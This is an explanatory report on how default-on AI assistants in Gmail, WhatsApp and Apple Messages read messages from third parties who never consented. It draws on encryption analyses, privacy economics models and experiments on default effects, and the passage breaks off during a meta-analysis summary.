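# Default-on AI agents in communication platforms and the consent of third parties

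## How AI assistants in messaging read other people's messages

Email, chat and meeting services now commonly include an AI assistant, which is software that uses a language model to read, summarise or draft messages for a user. An AI agent is an assistant that can also act with little supervision, for example by searching an archive or sending a reply. Providers release these tools either as default-on, which means they run unless the user opts out, or as opt-in, which means they stay inactive until the user switches them on.

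The setting that turns on an assistant belongs to one person, but other people wrote most of the messages in that person's inbox, and the assistant reads those too. These people are third parties, meaning people whose messages or details an assistant reads because of someone else's choice. (EU data protection law uses the term in a different, technical sense.) Some are also non-users, who have no account with the service that runs the assistant and so have no setting of their own to change. Third parties are exposed when the assistant processes their messages, whether or not any harm follows. Knowing how many users end up with an assistant switched on does not settle whether the people who write to them have agreed to anything.

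### One email, from arrival to summary

Suppose Ana, who has no Google account, writes to her friend Ben about a medical test. Ben lives in Chicago and has a free Gmail account, which comes with Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Over a week, they exchange about two dozen messages.

Ana's email provider passes her message to Google's mail servers. Her only decision was whether to write to Ben's address. If Ben used an address at his employer's domain, she could not tell from it that Google ran the mailbox. Google's servers hold the message in readable form, as ordinary email providers do, and scan it for spam without asking Ana or Ben.

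Gemini's summaries depend on a setting Google calls smart features. Brinkmann (2025) noted in *Gemini in Gmail may have been enabled by default* that whether this setting starts on or off depends on where the user lives. It starts on for Ben, though he could have unticked the box. If his employer had provided the account, an administrator could have turned smart features on or off for him. Google could also have shipped the feature switched off, as it does in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, where its help page lists "off" as the default.

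Ben then opens the thread. *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, Google's January 2026 announcement, says that when a user opens an email with dozens of replies, Gmail condenses the entire conversation into a few key points. The summary draws on Ana's messages as well as Ben's, though her first message alone might not have produced one. If no summary appears, Ben can press a button labelled "Summarize this email", according to Google's *Summarize an email thread with an AI Overview*. He can also minimise a summary, which hides the text without turning the feature off.

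The email stays in Ben's mailbox afterwards, as it would have anyway. According to Google's privacy commitments page, *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*, Gemini in Gmail does not store the user's prompt or its own output without the user's permission, and Google does not train Gemini or other generative models on the content. However, while smart features are on, Google may use the data to improve them, and what it learns may persist after the user switches them off or deletes the mail. Ben can also decide later, again without Ana's involvement, to share his mailbox with the separate Gemini app or with Google Search. Different terms then apply, under which Google may use the data for model training.

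Ben, his administrator if he had one, or Google could have refused to let the assistant read Ana's email, but Ana's only option was not to send it. Google's wording gives her no say because it counts mail in Ben's account as Ben's content, even when someone else wrote it. One of Google's examples is a flight confirmation the user has received.

### Four designs, and where the model runs

Some AI assistants read messages automatically, as Gmail's does to summarize threads. Others stay inactive in the app until someone calls them. A third kind searches an archive when the user asks a question, and a fourth starts work unprompted when a message arrives.

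In all of these cases, who can see the text depends partly on where the model runs. If it runs on the user's own phone or computer, the text need not leave the device. If it runs on the provider's ordinary servers, little besides the provider's policies limits what staff and other software can do with the text. It may also run on protected hardware, meaning servers whose processors isolate data during a computation so that, if the design works, even the company operating them cannot see it. What happens to the text afterwards also matters. A thread summary needs only inference, which is using a model to answer a request, and not training, which is using data to change the model.

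Defaults matter most for automatic reading, because it begins without anyone doing anything further. In Gmail, it depends on the smart-features setting, whose default varies by region, and on where each type of account has access. Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail* lists automatic thread summaries as available to free personal accounts in the United States only, and to paying subscribers and eligible workplace plans worldwide. A free account in Berlin gets no automatic summaries, whatever settings its owner chooses. A paying subscriber in Berlin gets them after switching the setting on, while Ben in Chicago gets them without doing anything.

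Google says smart features are off by default in the EU, but this may not always hold. Brinkmann found them switched on in one of his own accounts, though that is a single case and some earlier choice might explain it. Hawkins (2026), in *Gmail's AI Summaries Highlight A Growing Problem With Google's Gemini Expansion*, complained about opting out, because users who want Gemini out of Gmail must turn off all smart features in Google Workspace, the company's suite of office apps, and so lose tools in Docs and Sheets that are unrelated to other people's mail.

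Gmail's summaries run on Google's side. BGR's *Google Unveils Ambitious Gmail Overhaul, And It's All About AI* reports that the company described an isolated, secure architecture for Gmail requests at a press briefing. That description does not specify whether the isolation relies on hardware or on company rules. In eWeek's *Google Addresses Privacy Concerns Around Gemini in Gmail*, the head of the Gmail product said that Gemini processes only the specific request and does not retain the data. AI Inbox, a newer feature that Google gave to selected testers in January 2026 ahead of a wider release, draws more information from the mail. It ranks messages by importance and identifies a user's "VIPs", partly from how often they write to each other and partly from relationships it infers from message contents. If Ben used it, the software might infer his relationship to Ana.

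AI can also read messages automatically without using a server. Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on recent iPhones and Macs, can shorten incoming notifications into a line or two. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, examined these features and reported Apple's statement that models on the device produce the summaries, so summarising a WhatsApp or Signal notification should not by itself send its text to Apple. This arrangement exposes Ana much less than Gmail's does, though nobody has asked her permission in either case.

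### What end-to-end encryption covers

The companies that carry an ordinary email can read it, but the companies that run WhatsApp, Signal and iMessage cannot read messages in transit. Those apps use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the intended recipients read a message. As Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) explain in *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI*, the sender's device scrambles the message before handing it to the platform, which passes it along without being able to unscramble it. The recipient's device then recovers the original with a secret key that is stored on that device and that the platform cannot access. End-to-end encryption also requires that no outsider learn anything about the content, even its first letter or whether it contains a particular word.

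The recipient's device has to decrypt a message so that the recipient can read it, and any program the recipient has authorised can then read it too, even though the encryption has not failed. Privacy depends on where the program sends the text. If a phone writes a summary and keeps it, no outsider learns anything. But if the program sends the message, or even a one-line summary, to a company that can read it, someone other than the sender and recipient knows something about the content, and the strict guarantee that only those two can know it no longer holds.

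Knodel and colleagues hold that AI processing of encrypted messages can be compatible with end-to-end encryption if it happens on the device wherever possible and, when it can't, if no third party can see the content and the provider uses it only to fulfil that user's requests. They find that training a shared model on such messages is incompatible with end-to-end encryption under every arrangement they consider.

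Users often cannot check which side of that line a feature falls on. Android users can let Gemini read, summarise and answer notifications, including those from WhatsApp and Signal. This access is off by default. EFF looked for documentation of what Google collects from those notifications and found none. When EFF asked, Google replied only with general statements about safeguards.

### Meta AI in WhatsApp: always there, idle until called

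Meta AI, the chatbot built into WhatsApp, is the clearest case of an assistant that stays inactive until someone uses it. It appears in the app as a blue ring that users cannot remove, heise online's *WhatsApp function enables AI deactivation in chats* reported. WhatsApp (2026) acknowledged this in a video caption in March, adding that using the chatbot is optional and that it can read only the messages sent to it. The button is therefore on by default with no opt-out, but the reading, which is what matters to third parties, is off until someone addresses the chatbot.

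The person who shares a message with Meta AI need not be the person who wrote it. The notice users see when they first open the chatbot, quoted in DailyAI's *WhatsApp users angry over "optional" Meta AI that can't be turned off* (2025), says that it "can only read messages people share with it", and "people" includes every other member of the chat. *What WhatsApp's "Advanced Chat Privacy" Really Does* explains that if a friend types @Meta AI into a shared conversation and asks a question, that part of the exchange is no longer end-to-end encrypted and Meta may use it for training. According to Meta's account in Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, the company does not train its models on private messages with friends and family, but messages that someone in the chat chooses to share are available to it. The Irish internet-safety service Webwise notes that the opening notice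 also tells users to keep sensitive information out of the chatbot, which may retain what they type. The person typing gets this warning, but a friend whose news they paste in does not.

WhatsApp can also summarise unread messages, almost all of which are written by other people. The feature is opt-in and runs through a system on protected hardware that Meta calls Private Processing. WhatsApp states that neither it nor Meta can read the messages that pass through. Meta has published two audits of the system, including the faults the auditors found. Meta tells users of Messenger, another of its apps, more bluntly that the unread messages in a chat go to Meta AI and, as quoted by Information Age, that only the person who asked for the summary sees it.

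A recurring chain letter gets these details wrong. The version that circulated in German WhatsApp groups in June 2026 warned that Meta AI would soon be able to open all private chats and extract personal data unless group administrators turned on a privacy setting "by Saturday". ntv's *Nein, Meta-KI kann nicht auf Whatsapp-Gruppenchats zugreifen* (2026) (roughly, "No, Meta AI cannot access WhatsApp group chats") called the claim nonsense but noted that the setting is real and stops members of a chat from calling the assistant into it. Meta AI does not read group chats by itself, but a member can still share messages from one with it. The rumour about a company spying on everybody obscures this smaller, more ordinary risk.

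### The Apple Messages plug-in: one person opts in

On 20 August 2026 OpenAI released a plug-in that connects ChatGPT to Apple's Messages app on Macs with Apple's own processors. It lets ChatGPT search old conversations, summarise group chats, and draft and send replies across iMessage, SMS and RCS, the newer standard that is replacing SMS. According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026), the user must first install the plug-in and then grant ChatGPT access to contact names, permission to automate other apps, and Full Disk Access, a system-wide permission that extends well beyond Messages. The plug-in works in ChatGPT Work and Codex, the company's tools for longer tasks and for programming, but not in ordinary ChatGPT chats. In October OpenAI added similar plug-ins for Apple's iCloud mail and calendar.

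The plug-in's opt-in is strong because users must deliberately grant it Full Disk Access. Sataua (2026) reports in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* that, according to OpenAI, the plug-in runs locally by default, builds no index of the user's messages, and reads them only when a request calls for it. Judged only by how it treats its user, the plug-in does better than Gmail's summaries in Chicago.

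If one member of a ten-person group chat installs the ChatGPT plug-in for Messages, ChatGPT can search what the other nine have written, including messages from years before the plug-in existed. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to*, none of them "will be told". They may have chosen the app because it is encrypted. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages*, written for journalists who have to protect their sources, points out that people cannot always know whether a contact has given a chatbot access to the conversation. The US law firm Holland & Hart has warned lawyers that a client's plug-in could affect the confidentiality of their texts to that client.

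How much this changes is debatable, since anyone could already screenshot a text, forward it, or paste it into a chatbot. Two security specialists who spoke to Sataua disagreed about the comparison with spyware. Paul Walsh thought it apt, because the people on the other end will never know that another party is inside the app. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout found the word a little too strong, since spyware works without the user's permission and this feature is off until the user grants it, though he agreed that the integration gives up many of the benefits of encryption. Richardson's distinction holds for the user, but Walsh was talking about the other people in the conversation, whose messages the plug-in reads with the user's permission rather than their own.

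It is unclear how much message text leaves the user's Mac, although the plug-in is described as "local by default". The plug-in opens the message database on the Mac and keeps message content there unless the user chooses cloud storage. But it needs a language model to summarise messages, and ChatGPT's models ordinarily run on OpenAI's servers. The Next Web noted that OpenAI's release notes did not specify which parts of a conversation leave the Mac for summarising. Proton, which sells a competing assistant, argues that this text falls under the same rules as any other ChatGPT conversation, with training on by default for personal accounts, from Free to Pro, and off for business and education accounts. That matches OpenAI's general policy for connected apps, under which it may train on information from a personal account if "Improve the model for everyone" is on. If Proton is right, a user's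 training setting also determines whether OpenAI may train on messages that other people sent her.

### Assistants that start by themselves

Unlike an archive search, which starts with a user's question, an event-triggered task starts when a message arrives. OpenAI lets eligible users create ChatGPT tasks that run whenever a new message arrives in Gmail or in a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. If Ben had set one up, Ana's email would start the task before he had seen her message. The task can use whatever the connected account and its permissions allow, which may be much more than the new message, and it pauses when an action needs Ben's approval.

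Several of Ben's other settings affect what OpenAI keeps. If he has turned on ChatGPT's memory, it may store relevant details from the connected app for later conversations. OpenAI says ChatGPT can also use these details when it writes web searches, so a fact from Ana's email could in principle shape a query to a search engine. As with connected apps generally, OpenAI may use the data for training on personal plans, but by default it does not on business plans.

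Sending without review is a separate permission. The Messages plug-in asks the user to approve each message and its recipients, but the user can choose "Always allow sending to this chat". iClarified (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that this removes the last check before a message goes out in the user's name. OpenAI has also acknowledged that some tasks, such as those the user has given full access, can turn off the approval prompts. Software may then be both reading the friend's messages and writing the ones she receives.

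Users must opt in to the products in this group that take actions, while the default-on products mostly just read messages. This is fortunate for third parties, but it reflects the choices of a few companies in 2026 rather than a technical limit.

### Notice, consent and the right to object

A person has notice if she learns that an assistant reads her message. She has consented if she agreed beforehand and was free to say no. A right to object is weaker than consent because the processing starts without her agreement, and she can only have it stopped afterwards. Third parties sometimes get one of these without the others. When a friend types @Meta AI into a shared chat, both people can see it, so the other person gets notice, but only after the fact and without having consented. WhatsApp's chat-level setting gives the members of a chat something close to a right to object. The Messages plug-in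 and Gmail's summaries give the sender no notice, consent or right to object.

In the EEA, the UK and Switzerland, Google cites the user's consent as its legal basis for providing smart features, and the user gives it by switching the setting on. In the United States, where the setting starts on, the Thele lawsuit over Gemini has challenged whether users consented. Both concern the consent of users like Ben, not of people like Ana who write to them. If Ben moved from Chicago to Berlin, Ana's emails would be less likely to pass through Gemini, because fewer people switch a feature on than leave it on, but she still would not have agreed to it.

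Experts disagree about whether a recipient's AI should need the sender's consent to read a message. Dana McKay, a computing researcher at RMIT University in Melbourne, told Information Age that senders "should have to consent" before a recipient's AI reads a private email, since some messages contain medical or commercial secrets and some people simply want to write to a person. James Patto, a Melbourne lawyer, countered that spam filters have scanned incoming mail for decades and nobody expects senders to approve it. In his reading of Australian privacy law, the need for consent depends on the purpose. Mailbox owners who use a tool to manage their own inboxes don't need permission from every correspondent, but consent becomes much more relevant once a company uses the mail for something else, such as training AI.

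Patto's comparison fits Ben's thread summary fairly well, since the software condenses a conversation that Ben was about to read anyway and, according to Google, keeps neither the prompt nor the result. The comparison fits less well as the assistant does more. Abhinav Dhall of Monash University pointed out in the same article that AI systems can extract details and in some cases store patterns, which a person skimming the inbox would not do. A spam filter only decides whether a message gets through, while an assistant can work out that Ana matters to Ben, or find what she wrote about her test results when he asks a vague question about that spring three years later.

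## Why one person's setting exposes others: models and arithmetic

The privacy of Ana's message depends on what other people choose to share, a problem researchers call interdependent privacy. Biczók and Chia (2013), in *Interdependent Privacy*, introduced the term to describe Facebook users letting outside apps collect their friends' data, which Cambridge Analytica later exploited. Humbert, Trubert and Huguenin (2019), in *A Survey on Interdependent Privacy*, found several research communities studying the problem under seven different names, mostly in isolation. They trace the risk to data about several people, such as a group photo, and to data that seems to concern one person but reveals something about others, such as a DNA test that reveals information about relatives. An email thread is about more than one person, and an assistant that draws conclusions from Ben's mail could also reveal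 things about Ana that she never wrote.

Benjamin Mako Hill had run his own email server for almost 15 years so that no big company would hold all his personal mail, and he was spending hundreds of dollars a year on it. Then a friend who used Gmail pointed out that if all your friends use it, Google has your email anyway. Hill (2014) wrote a program that used message headers to count how many of the emails he had kept since 2004 had passed through Google's servers. About a third had, but that total included automatic mail from banks and shops. Among the messages he had replied to, which are a better sample of personal mail, Google had delivered 57% in 2013 and 51% in the first months of 2014. His friends' choices had therefore undone about half of the benefit of running his own server. These figures come from one man's inbox, and a company that stores a message has not necessarily run a language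 model over it.

Ben can expose other people without choosing anything. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (Liu, Acs and Biczók, 2025), a study of doorbell and security cameras, includes inaction among the things that can affect someone else's privacy, and leaving a default alone is inaction. Exposure also extends to people who write no messages. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) separates the main person whom data concerns from the "secondary subjects" who also appear in it. If Ana mentions that her sister had the same test, Ben's assistant processes the sister's medical information too.

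### Whether the assistant belongs in the conversation

Interdependent privacy explains how Ben can expose Ana, but not whether he has wronged her. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity offers a way to judge. It defines privacy as the flow of information according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. A patient loses no privacy by telling a doctor about a symptom, but she loses some if the doctor tells her employer.

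Humbert and colleagues list five things that define such a norm: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the "transmission principle", the terms on which it is shared. Ana's email is medical information about Ana, which she sends to Ben on the understanding that friends keep such things to themselves. When Gemini summarises the thread, the information is still about Ana's health, but it now goes from Ben's account to software on Google's servers, under the terms Google offered Ben.

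Whether that breaks a norm depends on what people expect of email, and those expectations are still forming. A summary that never leaves Ben's phone stays close to the original flow of information. But if an assistant remembers Ana's test result and later uses it in a web search, the information reaches a new recipient for a purpose unrelated to Ben reading his mail.

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, apply the theory to the ChatGPT plug-in for Apple's Messages. They argue that people who write in a private channel between two people have not agreed to have their messages passed to a service with different rules on retention, training and legal access. They also built a chatbot that imitated one of them, using ten years of his personal messages. His archive involved 2,949 other people, none of whom had explicitly consented. The researchers had ethics-board oversight,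 removed identifying details, did not train a model on the messages and planned to destroy the data at the end. An ordinary user who connects an archive of that size to an assistant has no such procedure.

Contextual integrity compares a new flow of information with existing norms, so it is clearest where people already agree. That is a weakness here, because people do not yet agree about assistants. If providers switch assistants on for everyone and people get used to them, the norm may come to include assistants without anyone having asked the senders.

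### How exposure grows with the number of recipients

How likely an assistant is to read a message depends on how many people receive it. Suppose Ana writes to *n* people, and each of them has an assistant switched on with probability *p*, independently of the others. One recipient's assistant is off with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* are off with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one assistant reads the message is therefore

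1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The table shows the result for three illustrative values of *p*: 5% for a little-used opt-in feature, 25% for a popular one, and 90% for a default-on feature that few people switch off.

| Recipients | *p* = 5% | *p* = 25% | *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25% | 90% |
| 3 | 14% | 58% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 40% | 94% | nearly 100% |
| 50 | 92% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

With a single recipient, the chance of exposure is *p*, so raising *p* from 5% to 90% makes exposure 18 times as likely. For a group of ten, the same change raises the chance from 40% to near certainty, an increase of about two and a half times. For a group of fifty, it makes little difference, because somebody in a group that size has probably switched the feature on even when *p* is 5%. A message is more likely than not to reach an assistant once it has 14 recipients if *p* is 5%, or three if *p*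 is 25%.

So defaults make the most difference in one-to-one messages, where people tend to write things they would not tell a group. An opt-in rule protects Ana fairly well when she writes only to Ben, but much less in a neighbourhood chat with fifty members, where her messages are exposed if even one member turns the agent on.

The number of assistants that read the message also matters, not only the chance that at least one does. The expected number is *n* × *p*, which for ten recipients is 0.5, 2.5 and 9 when *p* is 0.05, 0.25 and 0.9. Whatever the size of the group, it rises 18-fold from the lowest value of *p* to the highest. If the assistants belong to different companies, each is another place where someone might keep the text, train on it or lose it in a breach. If they all belong to one company that already stores the message, the ninth reading probably adds less risk than the first.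 Defaults therefore still have some effect in large groups, though how much depends on the risk each extra reading adds.

For an assistant that searches archives, *p* also grows with time, because it is the chance that a recipient connects the assistant at any point before deleting the message, and many people never delete anything. If Ben has a 5% chance each year of connecting one, the chance that he has done so after ten years is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Ana faces the same chance today if she writes to ten friends who each have a 5% chance of having connected one. A message she wrote in 2016 can be exposed in 2026 by an opt-in she could not have anticipated, because no such product existed when she wrote it.

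### When one decision covers everyone

The formula assumes that the recipients' settings are independent, and in a workplace they are not. Suppose Ana writes to ten people at one company whose administrator controls the assistant for everybody, and there is a 25% chance that the administrator has turned it on. Either all ten assistants read her message or none does. The chance of exposure is then 25%, not the 94% the formula gives, and it would still be 25% with a hundred recipients. The expected number of readings is still 2.5, but the actual number is either zero, with a 75% chance, or ten, with a 25% chance. If the ten people worked for two companies with separate administrators, the exponent in the formula would be the number of administrators, and the chance of exposure would be 1 − 0.75², or 44%.

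The same is true to a lesser extent among friends, who tend to use similar phones and apps. When people's settings match because of a shared cause, the simple formula overstates the chance that at least one assistant reads the message, but the expected number of readings stays the same.

A provider's default is also a shared cause, and it affects far more people than any office administrator's choice. If Gmail had offered automatic summaries in 2013 and 90% of its users had left them on, assistants would have had access to about half of Hill's personal correspondence (90% of the 57% in his count). If the feature had been opt-in and 5% of users had turned it on, the share would have been about 3%, assuming those users wrote to him as much as the rest did. Hill would have had no say in either case.

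One advantage of central control for outsiders is that a single person can answer for everyone. Ana could ask a hospital or a law firm whether its staff mailboxes use an assistant and get a usable reply. Asking fifty neighbours would be impractical, and their answers might be out of date by the following week.

### What the user's decision leaves out

Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside a decision an externality. Suppose that over a year Gemini's summaries save Ben time worth $50 to him, and that he values his own loss of privacy at $10. He gains $40 by leaving them on. Suppose also that Ana, whose medical news is in the thread, values her loss at $60. Together they are $20 worse off, but Ben keeps the feature on because he weighs only his own benefit and cost. In general, he will use it whenever his benefit exceeds his own cost, but the two of them gain overall only if his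 benefit exceeds their combined cost.

If Ana has the same assistant and the same figures apply to her, then when both switch it on, each gains $50 but loses $10 through their own assistant and $60 through the other's, for a net loss of $20. If both leave it off, neither loses anything. But each is $40 better off with their own assistant on, whatever the other does, so two sensible people can end up with a result that neither wants. They could bargain, since Ana would pay up to $60 for Ben to switch his off and he would accept anything over $40. However, she would have to know that his assistant was on, and then repeat the negotiation with everyone else she writes to.

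A default-on setting can make this worse. Suppose the summaries are worth only $5 to Ben, less than the $10 he loses. He would be $5 better off without them, but if finding the setting is more trouble than that is worth, he leaves them on and Ana still loses her $60. The default therefore keeps assistants running for the people who get least from them. With a default-off setting, though, some people who would benefit never get round to switching the feature on.

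These dollar figures are invented, and nobody has measured the loss to a person in Ana's position. It could be close to nothing for most messages, and she might even benefit if a summary helps Ben answer her sooner. But some evidence suggests that people give little weight to each other's data. In a Penn State study of social-media apps, people valued a single friend's information at less than three cents when the app had no need to collect it. The study is a decade old and covered app users rather than people reading email, but the low figure is consistent with Ben's indifference in the example.

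### Why informed consent does not cure it

The problem can persist even when users know exactly what they are agreeing to, as Choi, Jeon and Kim (2019) show in *Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities*. In their model, a single company offers an online service and earns extra revenue from its users' data. Every consumer understands the consequences, and the company collects nothing without consent. Some of the data still lets the company infer things about people who do not use the service, and these non-users suffer a fraction of the privacy loss that users do.

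That spillover weakens everyone's reason to refuse. Suppose a person would lose $10 worth of privacy by joining, but would still lose $6 worth by staying away because other people's data reveals information about her. Refusing saves her only $4 worth of privacy, so the company needs to offer her only $4 worth of service to get her to join. The company can offer less as it becomes able to infer more about people who stay away.

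Choi and colleagues prove that, for any given number of users, the company collects more data in total than is best for society. It collects too much data that reveals information about other people and, if anything, too little that doesn't. It can also end up with too many users if the spillovers are large enough, whereas a textbook monopolist serves too few. These results depend on the spillovers being harmful. If other people's data helps non-users on balance, the model no longer predicts an excessive loss of privacy.

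Choi and colleagues also test an opt-in rule, under which the company needs explicit consent to collect more than the socially best amount of data. If the company may offer a discount to those who agree, the rule can fail completely, because in one equilibrium everyone opts in and the company collects the same data and earns the same profit as before. Banning the discount helps, and can restore the best outcome when the extra data does little to improve the service. But when spillovers are strong, refusing protects a person so little that even a slight improvement in the service persuades her to agree. They suggest that an outright ban may be necessary for data that reveals a lot about others and contributes little to the service.

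A provider can have this effect without offering money. Google bundles Gemini with unrelated tools, which rewards people for leaving the setting on much as a discount would.

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that buys data to predict things about users who value their privacy differently. Each user has a trait the platform wants to estimate, and these traits are correlated across users. "Leaked information" about a user is the amount by which the platform's error in estimating her trait falls. The platform values each unit of leaked information at 1. If a user's data reveals nothing about anyone else, she should sell it when she values her privacy at less than 1, because the platform gains more than she loses, and keep it when she values her privacy at more than 1.

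In a simple example, two users have traits that are almost perfectly correlated. The first values privacy at one half and sells his data. The platform then knows nearly everything about the second user too, so she has little left to protect and will sell for almost nothing. Because her data also reveals his trait, his price falls as well, and the platform gets both people's data almost free. If the second user did not much mind, the only effect is that the platform keeps the gains. If she cared a great deal, the loss can be arbitrarily large, because the near-zero price she accepted does not reflect how much she valued her privacy.

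The correlation between users' traits need not be perfect. If it is 0.8 and two users value privacy equally, the formulas in *Too Much Data* imply that the platform can buy both users' data even if each values privacy at slightly more than twice what the data is worth to the platform. Each user accepts about 45% less than if the other had not sold.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the data market is efficient when the people who value privacy highly have data that is uncorrelated with everyone else's. If such a person's data is correlated with that of someone who cares less, the market is inefficient when she values her privacy highly enough. Under further conditions, total harm exceeds total benefit, and closing the market would leave people better off. In their example of two communities of ten people, one relaxed about privacy and the other concerned about it, fairly small correlations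 between the communities are enough for harm to exceed benefit. If the second group's concern is only just above the threshold, though, the benefits still exceed the harm. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse. *Personalization and Privacy Choice* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. When consumers share data, firms change what they offer in ways that often hurt other consumers, so too many people share.

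These proofs apply only partly to an assistant that reads mail. The models deal with inferences from one person's data about another, while Ben's mailbox contains Ana's actual words, so her exposure is more direct than the models require. But both main models concern companies that profit from what they learn about people. If Google summarises a thread for Ben, keeps nothing and trains on nothing, there is little of that kind of leakage. The models apply more naturally to features that build up knowledge about correspondents, such as AI Inbox's inferences about a user's relationships, and to services that train on connected messages.

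The models also leave out defaults, because everyone in them makes a deliberate choice, so they can't show how much harm a default-on setting adds. They do show that other people may end up badly off even when well-informed users opt in. The case against default-on settings therefore can't depend on the claim that asking Ben properly would have protected Ana.

### Couldn't the recipient have shared it anyway?

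The objection raised about the Messages plug-in, that recipients could always share what they receive, applies to all these assistants. Ana took that risk when she sent the message, and an assistant only gives Ben another way to do what he was already free to do.

The objection does not account for how often people do these things. Ana sent Ben about a dozen messages during their week of correspondence. If he pastes one message in a hundred into a chatbot, the chance that he pastes any of hers is about one in nine, and it will most likely be a single message. If instead an assistant reads his mail automatically and 90% of such users leave it on, there is a 90% chance that it can access all twelve. Forwarding also requires Ben to decide about a particular message, and as a friend he may well hesitate to share a medical result. An automatic feature removes that decision. Being able to betray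 a confidence also does not give him permission to do so, which is why contextual integrity treats forwarding itself as a possible breach.

Knodel and colleagues' analysis of encrypted messaging offers a different reply, which concerns the company's promise to its users. If Ben passes on a text that Ana sent him through an encrypted app, he may have let her down, but the service has still done what it said it would. The provider breaks its promise if the app's own assistant sends it the text in readable form. Knodel and colleagues write that such integration creates "systemic data flows at scale between previously separate systems", which friends passing on messages do not, however many of them do it. They recommend that messaging companies stop making unqualified claims of end-to-end encryption if any outsider, including the platform itself, uses the content of any conversation by default.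 They also recommend that AI features in encrypted apps generally be off until a user opts in.

Knodel and colleagues are partly concerned about people who never use the assistant. They fear that routine AI processing would turn encryption from something people can assume into an optional feature that companies give up for convenience. When an app encrypts everyone's messages by default, using it does not suggest that someone has something to hide, so a journalist's source stands out no more than a family planning a birthday.

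Their reply has limits. Even the most secure apps make exceptions to the strict guarantee. For example, if a user shares a link in Signal and the app shows a preview image, a little of the content reaches an outsider. Knodel and colleagues accept such features when they involve strictly limited text and users can turn them off, but they decline to say exactly where the limit lies. The argument also applies much less to ordinary email. Gmail's servers could always read Ana's message, and Google never promised her otherwise, so the case has to rest on the scale of the reading and on what the assistant does with the text.

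The objection therefore still has some force, especially for tools that wait for a person to act, such as Meta AI in WhatsApp. A friend who types @Meta AI into a chat has made much the same kind of decision as one who forwards a message. The objection is also correct that the assistant should be judged only by the exposure it adds to what Ana already faced from storage by the mail provider and ordinary human indiscretion. That may be very little in a fifty-person group chat, where somebody was always likely to take a screenshot, but it could be nearly all the exposure in a private exchange with one discreet friend.

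## Experiments on defaults and what they predict

Ana's chance of exposure depends on *p*, the share of her recipients who have an assistant switched on. Since the 1990s, researchers have run experiments on how much such a share changes when the options stay the same but the default differs. The best-known experiments concern organ donation, pensions and survey invitations, so applying their results to the assistant in Ben's inbox takes some guesswork.

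### Organ donors, pensions and survey invitations

In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be an organ donor there. Some read that residents were donors unless they said otherwise, some that residents were not donors unless they signed up, and the rest had to choose with no default. Changing the default answer took one click. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) reports that 82% agreed to donate when donation was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when they had to choose.

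People who had to choose therefore answered much like people who had to opt out. The opt-in rule moved answers away from what people said when asked. A company could use this to argue for a default-on assistant, since an opt-in setting would hide real demand. That argument works only if most people would say yes to the assistant when asked outright, and organ donation is an unusually popular cause.

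According to White and colleagues, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in 2001 that 86% of new employees took part in a retirement plan when it was the default, compared with 50% when employees had to sign up themselves.

Among the founding studies of defaults, *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (Johnson, Bellman and Lohse, 2002) is the closest to privacy. It asked 277 members of an online panel whether they would accept invitations to more health surveys. 48.2% agreed when they had to tick an empty box labelled "Notify me about more health surveys", and 96.3% agreed when they only had to leave a box labelled "Do NOT notify me" empty.

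Those two boxes differ in wording as well as in default, so the researchers showed other participants the same boxes already ticked. When "Notify me" was ticked in advance, 73.8% agreed, and when "Do NOT notify me" was ticked, 69.2% did. When boxes with the same wording are compared, the default accounts for about 26 points of the 48-point gap, and the wording accounts for most of the rest. In a second experiment, 235 people answered with yes and no buttons. The default again affected agreement, by about 30 points, but the negative wording lowered agreement instead of raising it as in the first experiment. Neither education nor experience online made people less susceptible.

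In the second experiment, participants who saw no preselected button agreed about as often as those whose default was to agree. Johnson and colleagues warned against treating this as people's true preference, because their panel consisted of people who had just volunteered to fill in a questionnaire. They left it to later research to determine whether the result would apply to privacy.

The organ-donation result held up better than the survey-invitation result when Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) repeated both experiments twenty years later with 1,920 Americans, in *Defaults versus framing*. Making donation the default raised agreement from 62.5% to 73.5%, a gap of 11 points compared with 40 in the original. The default for survey invitations had no detectable effect, with 60.5% agreeing under opt-out and 61.1% under opt-in. Wording had a much larger effect, with 91.7% agreeing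 when the question was positive and 28.9% when it was negative. The original survey-invitation experiment had only about 39 people per group, so its result may have been a false positive. Many people in the replication may also have misread the negative question, where they had to answer "No" to "Do NOT notify me" to agree.

So the experiment most similar to an AI privacy setting has the weakest support. However, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated only the version with yes and no buttons, which shows everyone both answers. They did not retest the empty tick boxes that gave 48% and 96%. Those boxes are more like a setting in a menu because people can skip them.

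### The average, and how much it hides

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people, 41,952 of them from a single set. The average effect size *d*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, was 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Where the outcome was yes or no, making an option the default raised the share of people choosing it by an average of 27 percentage points.

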